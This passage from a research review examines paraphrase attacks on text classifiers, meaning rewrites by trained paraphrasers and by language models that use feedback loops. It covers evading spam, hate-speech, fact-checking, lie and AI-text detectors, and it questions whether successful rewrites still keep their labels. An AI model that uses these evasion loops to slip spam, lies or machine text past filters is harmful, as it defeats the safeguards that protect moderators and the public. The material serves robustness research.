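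A more basic weakness of the similarity check is that similarity between sentence vectors mostly reflects topic and can miss a negation (*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*, 2025). In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to a version that negated the original.

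### Rewarding entailment in both directions

Kassem and Saad's TPRL, described in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), also trains a T5-type paraphraser by reinforcement learning, but it tests meaning differently. A language-inference model estimates the probability that the paraphrase follows from the original and the probability that the original follows from the paraphrase. The average of the two is the "mutual implication" score. Dropping a detail lowers the second probability and adding one lowers the first, so this test can catch changes that a contradiction check misses.

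However, TPRL adds the two goals together instead of requiring the second:

$$r = 0.5\,(1 - p) + 0.5\,MI$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label and $MI$ is the mutual implication score. A perfect paraphrase that leaves the confidence at 95% gets a reward of 0.525. One that cuts the confidence to 5% but has an $MI$ of 0.3 gets 0.625, so the model can get a higher reward by changing the meaning.

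Kassem and Saad afterwards discard rewrites with an $MI$ below 0.5. A rewrite that omits half the sentence can still pass with exactly 0.5, because it follows fully from the original even though the original doesn't follow from it at all.

Three annotators judged 100 successful adversarial examples from SST-2. The original sentiment was kept in 26 of 36 examples from TPRL (72%), 17 of 33 from SCPN (52%) and 10 of 31 from StyleAdv (32%). TPRL probably keeps labels better than StyleAdv, but the samples are small, and Qi and colleagues had found StyleAdv slightly ahead of SCPN in their own check.

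BERT's accuracy on the paraphraser's adversarial test examples fell from 64.4% to 34.8% after the paraphraser was trained with reinforcement learning. Training failed in one case, hate speech, where the paraphraser did not learn an effective attack on BERT.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Most recent trained paraphrasers attack classifiers that label a text as human-written or machine-written. A paraphrase can't invalidate this label, because a machine's rewrite of a machine's text is still machine-written. Attackers need to preserve the meaning only because they want to use the text.

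In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with a reward that weighted evading detectors ten times as heavily as sentence similarity. They set four detectors to mistakenly flag 1% of human texts. On average, the detectors caught 45.0% of the original machine-written texts, 28.4% after an ordinary paraphrase and 2.4% after a paraphrase by the trained model. The trained model needed only one try per text.

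The trained paraphraser's rewrites looked nearly as faithful as the ordinary paraphraser's on the similarity score used in the reward, 0.90 against 0.97. They scored much lower on two-way entailment, which was not part of the reward, at 0.32 against 0.97. A language model that rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 5 gave them 2.6 and the ordinary rewrites 4.1.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to control the trade-off more directly. Their method, DEPO, requires an average similarity of at least 0.85, measured with BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the closest word in the other. During training, the weight on similarity rises when the average is below this limit and falls when it is above.

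| Training | Success | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary paraphrase) | 3.0% | 0.854 |
| Evasion only | 89.5% | 0.798 |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 on similarity | 76.8% | 0.834 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 on similarity | 34.7% | 0.837 |
| DEPO, limit of 0.85 | 72.5% | 0.857 |

DEPO satisfied its limit and kept most of the attack's success. But when Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 0.90, the detector's average probability of "human" for the rewrites fell from 0.707 to 0.019, so the attack depends on having some room to change the text.

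The limit allows serious changes of meaning. Wang and colleagues chose BERTScore because it reacts more strongly than sentence vectors when two people swap roles. Changing "Nora beat Liam" to "Liam beat Nora" in a longer sentence lowered the vector similarity from 1 to 0.997 and the BERTScore from 1 to 0.92. That is still above the limit of 0.85, as are the scores of all five such examples they publish, including one that reverses whether a vaccine works in adults or in children. The limit also applies to the average score, so individual rewrites can fall below it. Neither study of detectors asked people whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

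### A trained attack that only swaps tokens

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, but it is a word-level attack rather than a paraphrase attack because it never restructures a sentence. It trains a small part of BERT to propose replacement tokens and changes at most three tokens per text. In the paper's example, replacing a full stop with the letter "g", which gives "those peopleg", changes a BERT classifier's answer from "entailment" to "neutral".

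The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers on two large entailment datasets, to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.9% and 0.8% on the two parts of MNLI. It used 13 to 16 queries per text on average. The same search with an untrained BERT had already reduced accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so training accounted for only part of the drop.

The reward has a term for similarity, but Chen and colleagues set its weight to zero in the final version, and they had no check on grammar. They also report no human labels, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be correct answers to inputs whose meaning the paraphrase changed. When Sun and colleagues attacked BERT on entailment, nearly half of the apparent errors were of this kind.

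## How well do large language models rewrite text to fool classifiers?

Reinforcement learning trains a paraphraser against one classifier, but the training can take many thousands of queries. An attacker with a large language model can skip the training and prompt the model to reword a message, keep its meaning and get it past the filter. Most of these attacks use some version of the same loop.

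1. Submit the text to the victim model and record the label, along with the confidence if the victim model reports it.
2. Give the language model the text, the label to get rid of, and the conditions that the rewrite must meet.
3. Submit the rewrite. If the label has changed and the rewrite passes a check on meaning, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the failed rewrite and its result to the prompt, request another version and go back to step 3.

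The feedback goes into the prompt and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, so the model starts from scratch on the next text.

An attacker can also use only part of the loop, either by requesting a paraphrase without mentioning a classifier or by stating the goal and accepting the first result. These simpler versions are worth measuring separately because, if an ordinary paraphrase flips many predictions, people who tidy up their prose with a chatbot will cause classification errors without meaning to.

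*An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes PromptAttack, an early attack that prompts the victim model to write adversarial examples against itself. The prompt contained the original text with its correct label, a request for a new text with the same meaning that the model would misclassify, and an instruction to make a particular kind of edit to the characters, the words or the whole sentence. A filter discarded rewrites that changed the meaning too much. Against Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, PromptAttack succeeded much more often than the ready-made examples in the Adversarial GLUE benchmark. Xu and colleagues also found that a simple emoji could mislead GPT-3.5.

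### One neutral rewrite

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used two plain rewrites, made without any feedback, as baselines for a stronger attack. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rewrite each claim once as a neutral paraphrase and once in a conversational tone, with instructions not to change the facts.

They compared these with three cruder attacks. One replaced about 10% of the words with dictionary synonyms, one put typos into about 10% of the words, and one swapped the positions of a few words. The claims came from FEVER, which has short claims about Wikipedia topics, and FEVEROUS, which has longer ones. Three classifiers, based on RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, labelled each claim true or false, using either the claim alone or the claim with the relevant Wikipedia passages.

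The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over the three classifiers.

| Attack | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Informal restyling | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Synonyms | 7.8 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Typos | 6.8 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Words trading places | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

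Neutral rewording lowered accuracy only a little here. The drop was smaller than for synonyms or typos in every column, and about the same as for shuffling a few words.

Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from rewrites that changed a claim's correct label. Leite and colleagues checked by hand whether labels still held after their main attack, but they did not check these baselines. The synonym attack chose replacements without regard to context, which could easily make a true claim false. Paraphrasing can also change a claim's meaning. The example in the paraphrasing prompt changes a senator "voted for the amendment" to "supported" it, and a senator can support an amendment without voting for it.

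A classifier with evidence can compare the claim with the passages, and a good paraphrase leaves that comparison intact. Without evidence, it has only the claim's wording and what it learned in training, which may be why the paraphrase did more damage on FEVER in that setting. A classifier that detects lies from a written account also lacks evidence, and a single neutral rewrite did far more damage there.

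### People and a language model against a lie detector

Pfründer and colleagues tested people and a language model with the same feedback loop and the same classifier, which distinguishes true stories from invented ones. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

The stories came from Hippocorpus, a dataset in which some people wrote about an event from their own lives and others made up a story from a short summary of someone else's experience. Pfründer and colleagues shortened each story to about 500 characters and trained ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, on 4,542 of them. It classified 505 others with 78% accuracy and an AUC of 0.86. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true story as more truthful than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

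The attacks used the 262 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. Each of 330 paid participants attacked one story, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, also made 330 attacks. Both got the same instructions to reverse the classifier's label, keep the meaning, write natural and grammatical English, and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, they received the new label and confidence along with those of their earlier attempts. An attack ended when the label changed or after ten attempts.

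| Attacker | Lies that passed as truth | Truths that passed as lies | Both together | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 0.77 |

People and Llama had almost identical overall attack success rates. People succeeded about half the time, whether they were trying to make a lie look true to the classifier or a true story look false. Llama, by contrast, nearly always succeeded with lies and almost never with true stories.

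People took 46% more attempts than Llama to reach their best result, though Pfründer and colleagues had expected them to need fewer. The researchers also wrongly predicted that both attackers would reduce the classifier to guessing, but correctly predicted that people would be better at making truths sound like lies.

Llama looks like the weaker attacker by AUC because AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks true stories above invented ones. Suppose the classifier gives every true story a 90% probability of being true and every invented story 10%. If a rewriter raises the invented stories to 60% and leaves the true ones alone, the classifier accepts every invented story as true, but the AUC is still 1. If a rewriter instead moves the true stories to 45% and the invented ones to 55%, the classifier accepts just as many invented stories, but the AUC is 0. Llama resembled the first rewriter.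 Stopping each attack as soon as the label changes also keeps the AUC higher, because it leaves many invented stories only slightly above 50%.

Measuring the drop from an AUC of 0.86 also understates the attack's effect, because that figure covers all 505 test stories. The classifier had labelled the attacked stories correctly with at least 80% confidence, so it ranked every true story among them above every invented one, and their AUC started at 1.

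The 90.6% matters most for screening insurance claims or witness statements, because liars have a reason to rewrite their accounts and honest people have little reason to make theirs sound false. The most realistic test would compare rewritten false accounts with unaltered true ones, but neither AUC is based on that comparison.

### Why Llama succeeded in only one direction

Llama might have understood the task but known only how to make stories sound truthful, or any rewriting might have made stories look truthful to this classifier. To test this, Pfründer and colleagues had Llama paraphrase each of the same stories once, with a prompt that did not mention lies or classifiers.

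| Llama's task | Tries | Lies flipped | Truths flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, no goal given | 1 | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Reverse the verdict, first attempt only | 1 | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Reverse the verdict, with feedback | Up to 10 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

Plain rewriting got more than a third of the lies classified as true, so anyone who has a chatbot polish an invented story has a fair chance of getting it past this classifier without meaning to. Telling the model the goal raised that share by another 18 points. Plain paraphrasing also lowered the classifier's confidence by 32 points on lies but only 1 point on truths. Pfründer and colleagues point out that extreme scores tend to drift back towards the middle, so some drop in confidence was likely after any rewrite, but that drift should have affected true stories too.

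The experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed. If each plain paraphrase had an independent 35.4% chance of flipping a lie, at least one of ten would succeed on about 99% of lies. Real attempts are not independent, so the true rate would be lower, but it might still be close to 90.6%. A run with ten plain paraphrases per story would settle this.

The rewrites suggest why the effect runs in only one direction. According to a theory called reality monitoring, accounts of real experiences contain more sensory detail and fewer words about thinking than invented ones. People raised a score based on this theory when disguising lies and lowered it when disguising truths, but Llama raised it in both cases. Llama also made the prose harder to read by about eight school grades on a standard formula, compared with three for people, and added more positive words.

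One person and Llama each rewrote a story about taking a niece out for waffles, trying to fool a classifier that had labelled it a lie with 84% confidence. The person's first attempt kept the time of day and the chatty tone, and the classifier labelled it true with 78% confidence. Llama's first attempt dropped the time, called the niece "lovely" and ended with a wish to "create lasting memories". The classifier still labelled it a lie, but with only 50.4% confidence.

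Pfründer and colleagues suspect that Llama's training to be helpful and honest left it without a good representation of how liars write. They did not test this, which would require comparing the model before and after that training. They chose Llama as the most effective attacker after also trying Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. All three lowered the classifier's confidence more on lies than on truths, and Llama had the largest gap. It lowered confidence by an average of 60 points on lies and 10 on truths, compared with 46 and 10 for Gemma and 35 and 17 for Qwen. All three worked from a single prompt without examples.

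The classifier may also account for some of the pattern. On four other deception datasets, including hotel reviews and trial testimony, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.61, barely better than guessing. The features it learned from recalled stories in Hippocorpus may have little to do with how people lie elsewhere, and Llama's polished prose may have resembled those stories for reasons unrelated to honesty.

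The polish of Llama's rewrites also makes them easy to spot. A simple statistical model using 30 linguistic features distinguished them from the originals without error on a test set of 114 texts. It was about 70% accurate on human rewrites. A screening system could add such a check, but it would also flag honest people who had used a chatbot to fix their grammar.

### Does a rewritten lie stay a lie?

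Pfründer and colleagues checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the original stories, because judges can't label these stories from the text alone. They showed 349 new participants a three-sentence summary of the original event, such as one about moving house and getting a dog, with either the original story or a rewrite. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the story "follows realistically from the summary".

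The originals had an average rating of 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. Llama's ratings were not significantly different from the originals', so Pfründer and colleagues kept all of its rewrites. They removed 70 of the 293 human rewrites, one by one from the lowest-rated up, until there was no longer strong evidence that the rest were worse than the originals. They had already excluded 37 participants who failed attention checks and 52 of Llama's attacks in which at least one attempt was too short. The final comparison had 223 human attacks and 278 by Llama.

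This procedure judged the two groups by their averages, so it could keep a poor rewrite by Llama and remove an equally poor human one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the cut-off for human rewrites was about 2.7, and roughly 18 of Llama's rewrites fell below it, too few to change the main result.

The check is also lenient. A three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story's details, so a rewrite can drop the time, the restaurant and the whipped cream and still follow from the summary. Even the originals scored well below 5. Llama's smooth, general prose may have earned high ratings partly because it reads like a summary.

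Even a perfect check that a rewrite preserves meaning would not show whether the original label still applies. In Hippocorpus, writers based the invented stories on summaries of real events, so a true story and an invented one can make the same claims. The label depends on how the writer came to write the text, which a reader cannot observe.

Rewording a lie is very unlikely to change its correct label. An invented story about breakfast with a niece is still invented after rewording, much as a machine's paraphrase of machine-written text is still machine-written. This is less clear for true stories. A stranger who rewrites one and adds an invented detail has made it partly false, so a classifier that then calls it deceptive is partly right. The 90.6% figure for lies is therefore more reliable than the 52.2% figure for truths that people passed off as lies.

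### Explaining why the filter caught the text

Llama had only a label and a confidence score to guide its changes. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) gave the rewriter more help. The models under attack were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, which classified texts from a prompt without any training for the task.

In their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), the same language model does four jobs in separate conversations.

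- The first explains why the victim model gave the text its label. The explanation is a guess, because the attacker sees only the label.
- The second turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
- The third follows the instructions and writes the new version.
- The fourth scores the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the label changes and the similarity score is at least 7 for GPT-4o or 6 for Llama. Otherwise the results go into a new round of explanation and instructions, up to eight rounds in total.

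A simpler attack, Static Deceptor (StaDec), leaves out the first two jobs. The rewriter gets the same instructions every time, and its only feedback is whether its last version fooled the victim model and passed the similarity check. With GPT-4o, StaDec cost about 1.5 cents per text and DyDec about 7 cents.

Sultana and colleagues attacked only harmful texts, so every successful attack made the classifier label a harmful text as harmless. They used two sets of spam and one set each of hateful or offensive tweets, severely toxic comments, and political statements that fact-checkers had rated blatantly false. The second spam set had 300 texts and the others had 100 each, minus those that the victim model already misclassified.

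| Task | GPT-4o: DyDec | GPT-4o: StaDec | Llama: DyDec | Llama: StaDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Second spam set | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

When run on the same texts with its main filters on wording and meaning switched off, PromptAttack succeeded on at most 1.2% of any set. Fixed instructions that could mislead GPT-3.5 did not work on models one generation newer, but instructions that adapted to the text and the result did.

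The explanations made less difference than the table might suggest. With GPT-4o, StaDec did about as well as DyDec on everything except text-message spam. With Llama, StaDec did better on both spam sets, but Sultana and colleagues found that many of its rewrites were short fragments of the originals, and Llama had still scored these as very similar to the originals. DyDec also achieved much of its success in the first rounds, before feedback could help much.

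### Hate speech without the hate

Sultana and colleagues used a language model rather than human judges to check whether the rewrites preserved the original meaning. Their published examples suggest that many of the rewrites that fooled the classifier changed the text's correct label.

One original tweet rates a woman six out of ten and calls her a sexist slur. DyDec generated instructions to keep the meaning but remove "any hateful or offensive language" and make the tweet respectful. The rewrite gives "this person" a six. Rating people is still rude, but a moderator could reasonably allow the rewrite, so a classifier that allows it has made no clear mistake.

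Another example is a false statement that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that later failed. In the rewrite, he "supported" the guarantee. This weaker claim may be true, so here too the attack changed what the classifier was supposed to judge.

The similarity check missed such changes. GPT-4o gave the rewritten hateful tweets an average similarity score of 8.6 out of 10, higher than for text-message spam, toxic comments or political statements. The rewrites still covered the same people and events, but that is weak evidence of whether a tweet is hateful. GPT-4o can detect a reversal of meaning. It gave a score of 1 to a pair of sentences about a project's "complete success" and "complete failure", which BERTScore rated 0.96 out of 1.

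Sultana and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call a neutralising effect, but argue in partial defence that classifiers overreact to slang. One toxicity detector scored a sentence advising people not to use a sexist slur at 0.97. If a classifier depends that heavily on particular words, a rewrite that drops the words and keeps the contempt is a valid adversarial example. One of their rewrites comes close. It removes the swearing from a furious message to a Wikipedia editor but still accuses the editor of "harming Wikipedia's credibility with every questionable action", which may or may not be toxic depending on the moderator's rules.

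The success rates on hate speech are also far above those of StyleAdv and SCPN, perhaps because ordinary paraphrasing seldom removes abusive words. A language model told to remove those words will do so, but they are often what made the text hateful.

Spam gives better evidence of a real weakness, because its purpose can survive almost any rewording. In one example, a message telling the reader to call a freephone number about a "customer service announcement" became a polite note about changes to a monthly subscription, with the same number. Little of the original wording is left, but the message is still meant to get the reader to call, and most people would still consider it spam.

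Many spam rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put the real ones back, and Sultana and colleagues did not test whether the filter would then catch the message. When GPT-4o both rewrote the text and classified it, success rates were lowest on spam, at 25–52%, and highest on hateful tweets, whose labels are the most doubtful.

### Attacks on a different model

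An attacker often doesn't know which model a platform uses, so Sultana and colleagues used DyDec with GPT-4o to attack Llama. The attack succeeded on 53.1% of the text-message spam, 47.8% of the second spam set, 93.1% of the hateful tweets, 53.0% of the toxic comments and 60.9% of the false statements.

Against the same victim model, Llama succeeded on 86% of the toxic comments and all of the false statements. GPT-4o was the more capable writer, so its lower rates may come from its stricter similarity checks. If so, a better checker would have rejected many of Llama's extra successes. The comparison can't prove this because both the writer and the checker changed.

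They also tested DyDec's successful rewrites on ready-made classifiers not used in the attack. Between 68% and 100% of the rewrites fooled these too, including all of the rewritten hateful tweets. Sultana and colleagues take this as a sign that many models share the weakness. But the tweets could also have transferred perfectly because they were no longer hateful, in which case any accurate classifier would label them harmless. Paraphrasing them again restored the original label for only 1–2%, which fits this explanation. The transfer rates for spam, from 82% to 99%, are more convincing because those messages were more likely to still be spam.

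Human labels on a sample of the rewrites would settle most of these doubts, at little cost compared with the attack.

### Can an optimised paraphrase stay faithful?

Rewriting with feedback does not have to distort the text. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026), a language model repeatedly paraphrased a research paper's abstract to get a higher score from an automated reviewer, using earlier paraphrases and their scores as examples. Automatic checks discarded paraphrases that differed too much from the original or read unnaturally.

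Three doctoral students compared 64 rewritten abstracts with the originals. They rated similarity of meaning from 0 (completely different) to 2 (the same), and naturalness on a similar scale.

| Rewrite | Same meaning (three raters) | Natural wording (three raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 1.8, 1.7, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Optimised paraphrase | 1.7, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.6 |
| Optimised with no requirement to keep the meaning | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.4, 1.6, 1.4 |

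The optimised paraphrases were as faithful as the plain ones, within the study's precision. The third row is for a jailbreak-writing method that Kaneko ran on the same task. Its abstracts read almost as naturally but often meant something else, so fluent output doesn't show that a rewriter has kept to the facts.

The optimised paraphrases were rated about as highly as plain ones, but the plain ones did not always preserve the meaning either. An average rating near 1.7 means that between a seventh and a third of the ratings fell short of "the same".

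Abstracts may also be an easy case, because the search can raise an automated reviewer's score by changing the wording without changing the paper's claims. A hateful tweet leaves much less room for this, because the words that trigger the classifier are largely the ones that make the tweet hateful.

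## How often do people agree that the label survived?

Researchers have asked people to check most of the attacks described so far. Validity, the share of successful examples that kept the original label, ranges from about a third to about four-fifths.

| Attack | Study | Texts | Examples judged | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Iyyer and colleagues | Film reviews | 100 | 77% |
| SCPN | Kassem and Saad | Film reviews | 33 | 52% |
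| SCPN | Qi and colleagues | Film reviews | 200 | 43% |
| Round-trip translation | Iyyer and colleagues | Film reviews | 100 | 68% |
| StyleAdv | Qi and colleagues | Film reviews | 200 | 49.5% |
| StyleAdv | Kassem and Saad | Film reviews | 31 | 32% |
| AESOP | Sun and colleagues | Film reviews | 404 | 81% at most |
| AESOP | Sun and colleagues | Entailment pairs | 341 | About 53% |
| TPRL | Kassem and Saad | Film reviews | 36 | 72% |
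| Trained paraphraser | Roth and colleagues | Financial news | From 41 sentences | 59% |

The language-model attacks have no comparable figure. Pfründer and colleagues asked judges to rate whether a story followed from a summary, and Sultana and colleagues used a language model instead of people to check the rewrites.

SCPN appears three times, with validity rates of 77%, 52% and 43%. The 52% figure comes from only 33 examples, so its margin of error is about 17 points. The 77% and 43% figures have margins of about eight and seven points, so chance can't explain the gap between them. Differences in the question the judges answered, the rule for combining their answers, and the victim model can explain it.

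### The question and the vote

Iyyer and colleagues asked workers to label the paraphrase, while Qi and colleagues asked whether the rewrite had the same sentiment as the original.

People who label a text by itself sometimes disagree with the dataset even when nobody has altered the text. To measure this while building Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers who had passed a screening test to label 100 unaltered examples per task. On SST-2, individual workers matched the dataset's label 89.2% of the time, and their combined vote matched it 95.0% of the time. On MNLI, an entailment dataset with three labels, the figures were 80.4% and 85.0%. If one person judged each MNLI example, even a paraphraser that always preserved the label would appear to change it about a fifth of the time.

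Morris and colleagues point out that people asked to rate the "similarity" of two sentences may give a high score when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. When they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, ratings averaged 3.28 and 2.70 out of 5 for two well-known word-level attacks, where 3 means "not sure".

The rule for combining votes also matters. Suppose each judge independently gives a rewrite its original label with the probability in the first column. The other columns show how often the rewrite would count as valid.

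| One judge | Majority of three | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 60% | 65% | 34% |

For clear texts the rules nearly agree. For doubtful ones, a majority of three passes almost twice as many as four out of five.

A rewrite can also pass on its median rating and fail on its average. If three judges rate a rewrite 5, 5 and 1 for preserving meaning, the median is 5, which meets the minimum median of 4 that Ribeiro and colleagues used. The average is 3.7, which is below the minimum average of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed.

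### A better classifier makes the same attack look worse

Validity falls as the victim model improves, as the formula for StyleAdv implied. For example, suppose a paraphraser changes the true label of 10% of the texts it rewrites. A strong classifier and a weak one both give the new label to 90% of the texts whose label changed. Of the rewrites that kept their label, the strong classifier misclassifies 5% and the weak one 30%.

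| Out of 1,000 rewrites | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions among the 900 that kept their label | 45 | 270 |
| Changed predictions among the 100 that lost it | 90 | 90 |
| All changed predictions | 135 (13.5%) | 360 (36%) |
| Validity | 33% | 75% |

Both columns use the same rewrites. Validity falls from three-quarters to one-third only because the strong classifier makes fewer real mistakes but gives just as many correct answers that count as attack successes.

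This selection effect also distorts the comparison between the classifiers. The strong classifier makes a sixth as many genuine errors as the weak one, but its raw count of changed predictions is still 38% as high.

SCPN's two main validity figures, 77% and 43%, fit this pattern. Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM that got about 17% of ordinary reviews wrong. Qi and colleagues attacked BERT and two related models, and BERT got about 8% of ordinary reviews wrong in Sun and colleagues' experiment. If the paraphraser's 10% and the classifier's 90% stay fixed, a validity of 77% implies that the classifier misclassifies 33% of rewrites that keep the label, and a validity of 43% implies that it misclassifies about 7.5%. Those error rates are plausible for an LSTM and for BERT, respectively.

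We can't be sure that the classifier caused the drop, because Iyyer and colleagues also filtered SCPN's output and asked their judges a different question. AESOP may have kept up to 81% of its labels against BERT, so a better paraphraser can apparently make up for a stronger victim model. To isolate the classifier's effect, researchers would have to test both models on the same rewrites and use the same judges.

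### Judging the rewrites that failed

If the selection effect is real, rewrites that fooled the classifier should have lost their label more often than rewrites that didn't. In most studies, judges see only the rewrites that fooled the classifier. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) also includes judgements on those that didn't.

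In one study, 43 crowd workers each took four film reviews and changed single words, trying to make a RoBERTa classifier get the sentiment wrong. They saw the classifier's response after every change and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. Four word-level attack programs then attacked the same 170 reviews. Other people rated the sentiment of each rewrite from 1 to 5, and a rewrite counted as keeping its label if its average rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label.

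| Who made the changes | Success rate | Label kept when the attack succeeded | Label kept when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |

The other two programs succeeded on all or nearly all of the reviews, so they left almost no failures to compare.

The successful attacks lost their labels more often in every row. The figures also give estimates of the two quantities assumed in the toy example. About 26% of the reviews that people altered lost their original sentiment, and RoBERTa correctly changed its prediction on 80% of those. For the two programs, RoBERTa changed its prediction on 81% and 82% of the reviews that lost their sentiment. The estimates for the programs rest on only 10 to 20 reviews each, but they are close to the 90% assumed above.

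People were worse than the programs at preserving sentiment, even though they were told to preserve it. Pfründer and colleagues found something similar with whole-text rewriting, where judges rated the human rewrites lower than Llama's.

The length of a text affects how easily it loses its label. One review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its author had seen. A program replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which reversed the meaning of the sentence. The judges still gave the whole review the lowest sentiment rating, because the rest of it was plainly negative. Most paraphrase attacks in the opening table worked on single sentences, which have no surrounding text to offset such a change.

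### What Adversarial GLUE threw away

The largest human check of these attacks comes from Adversarial GLUE. Wang and colleagues applied 14 kinds of attack to five GLUE tasks and ran the output of eight automatic ones, including SCPN, through several filters.

1. They ran each attack against one of three victim models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. SCPN used its ten most common templates.
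2. They kept an example only if it also fooled the other two models.
3. They discarded word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks such as SCPN, they kept the examples with the highest BERTScore similarity to the originals.
4. They recruited 100 crowd workers per task and gave them 20 practice examples with the answers. Only those who got at least 85% right went on to the real work, which left 70 workers for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI.
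5. Five of these workers labelled each remaining example. An example stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them agreed on a label and it was the original one.

The filters cut SCPN's success rate from 65.4% to 6.9% on SST-2, from 87.7% to 6.8% on MNLI, and from 44.4% to 1.5% on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. After filtering, none of the eight attacks had a success rate above 11% on any task.

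Wang and colleagues' own breakdown of the filters doesn't support their summary that around 90% of the examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The breakdown covers the five word-level attacks, and the table below adds up the averages for each task. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE is the small entailment dataset that Sun and colleagues also used.

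| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by people | Kept | Share of what people saw that they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

People rejected only 10–14% of the examples. The automatic filters removed 77–85%, mostly because they failed to fool the other two models. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be a perfect paraphrase, so SCPN's 6.9% is not an estimate of its valid success rate. The published figures include no breakdown for SCPN, so we can't tell how many of its rewrites people rejected.

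The rejection rate among the examples that people did see is still high, at 53–71%, but it combines two outcomes. In 18–31% of cases, at least four workers agreed on a label other than the original. In another 31–52%, no label got four votes, but some of those examples probably had three votes for the original label and would have counted as valid under the majority rule that Qi and colleagues used. On SST-2, the word-level attacks' validity by majority vote could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 82%.

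Many of the examples were hard to label, though. Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The workers' kappa was 0.74 on unaltered SST-2 sentences and averaged 0.26 on attacked ones. On QNLI it fell from 0.68 to 0.11.

The rejection rate also can't be applied to the examples that people never saw. Requiring an example to fool three models strengthens the selection effect, because a competent model should change its prediction when the label really changes, and that counts as being fooled. In the toy example, the strong classifier changed its prediction on 45 valid rewrites and 90 invalid ones. Suppose each of two further models repeats a mistake on a valid rewrite half the time and follows a real label change 90% of the time. About 11 valid rewrites and 73 invalid ones would survive, so the valid share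 would drop from 33% to 13%. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect, since it probably removed some of the worst rewrites before people saw them.

A few bad examples got through all the filters. In one published QQP example, SCPN turned "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" into "You can learn MMA at 24?" The other question in the pair asks about learning MMA at 24. The pair is labeled as not equivalent, which was correct before SCPN changed the age. The models classified the rewritten pair as equivalent, which looks correct.

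### Word swaps lose labels too

Word-level attacks might keep the label more reliably because they change less of the text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine of them in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 short reviews of films and services. Each participant read a mix of altered and original reviews, one at a time, and labelled each "positive" or "negative".

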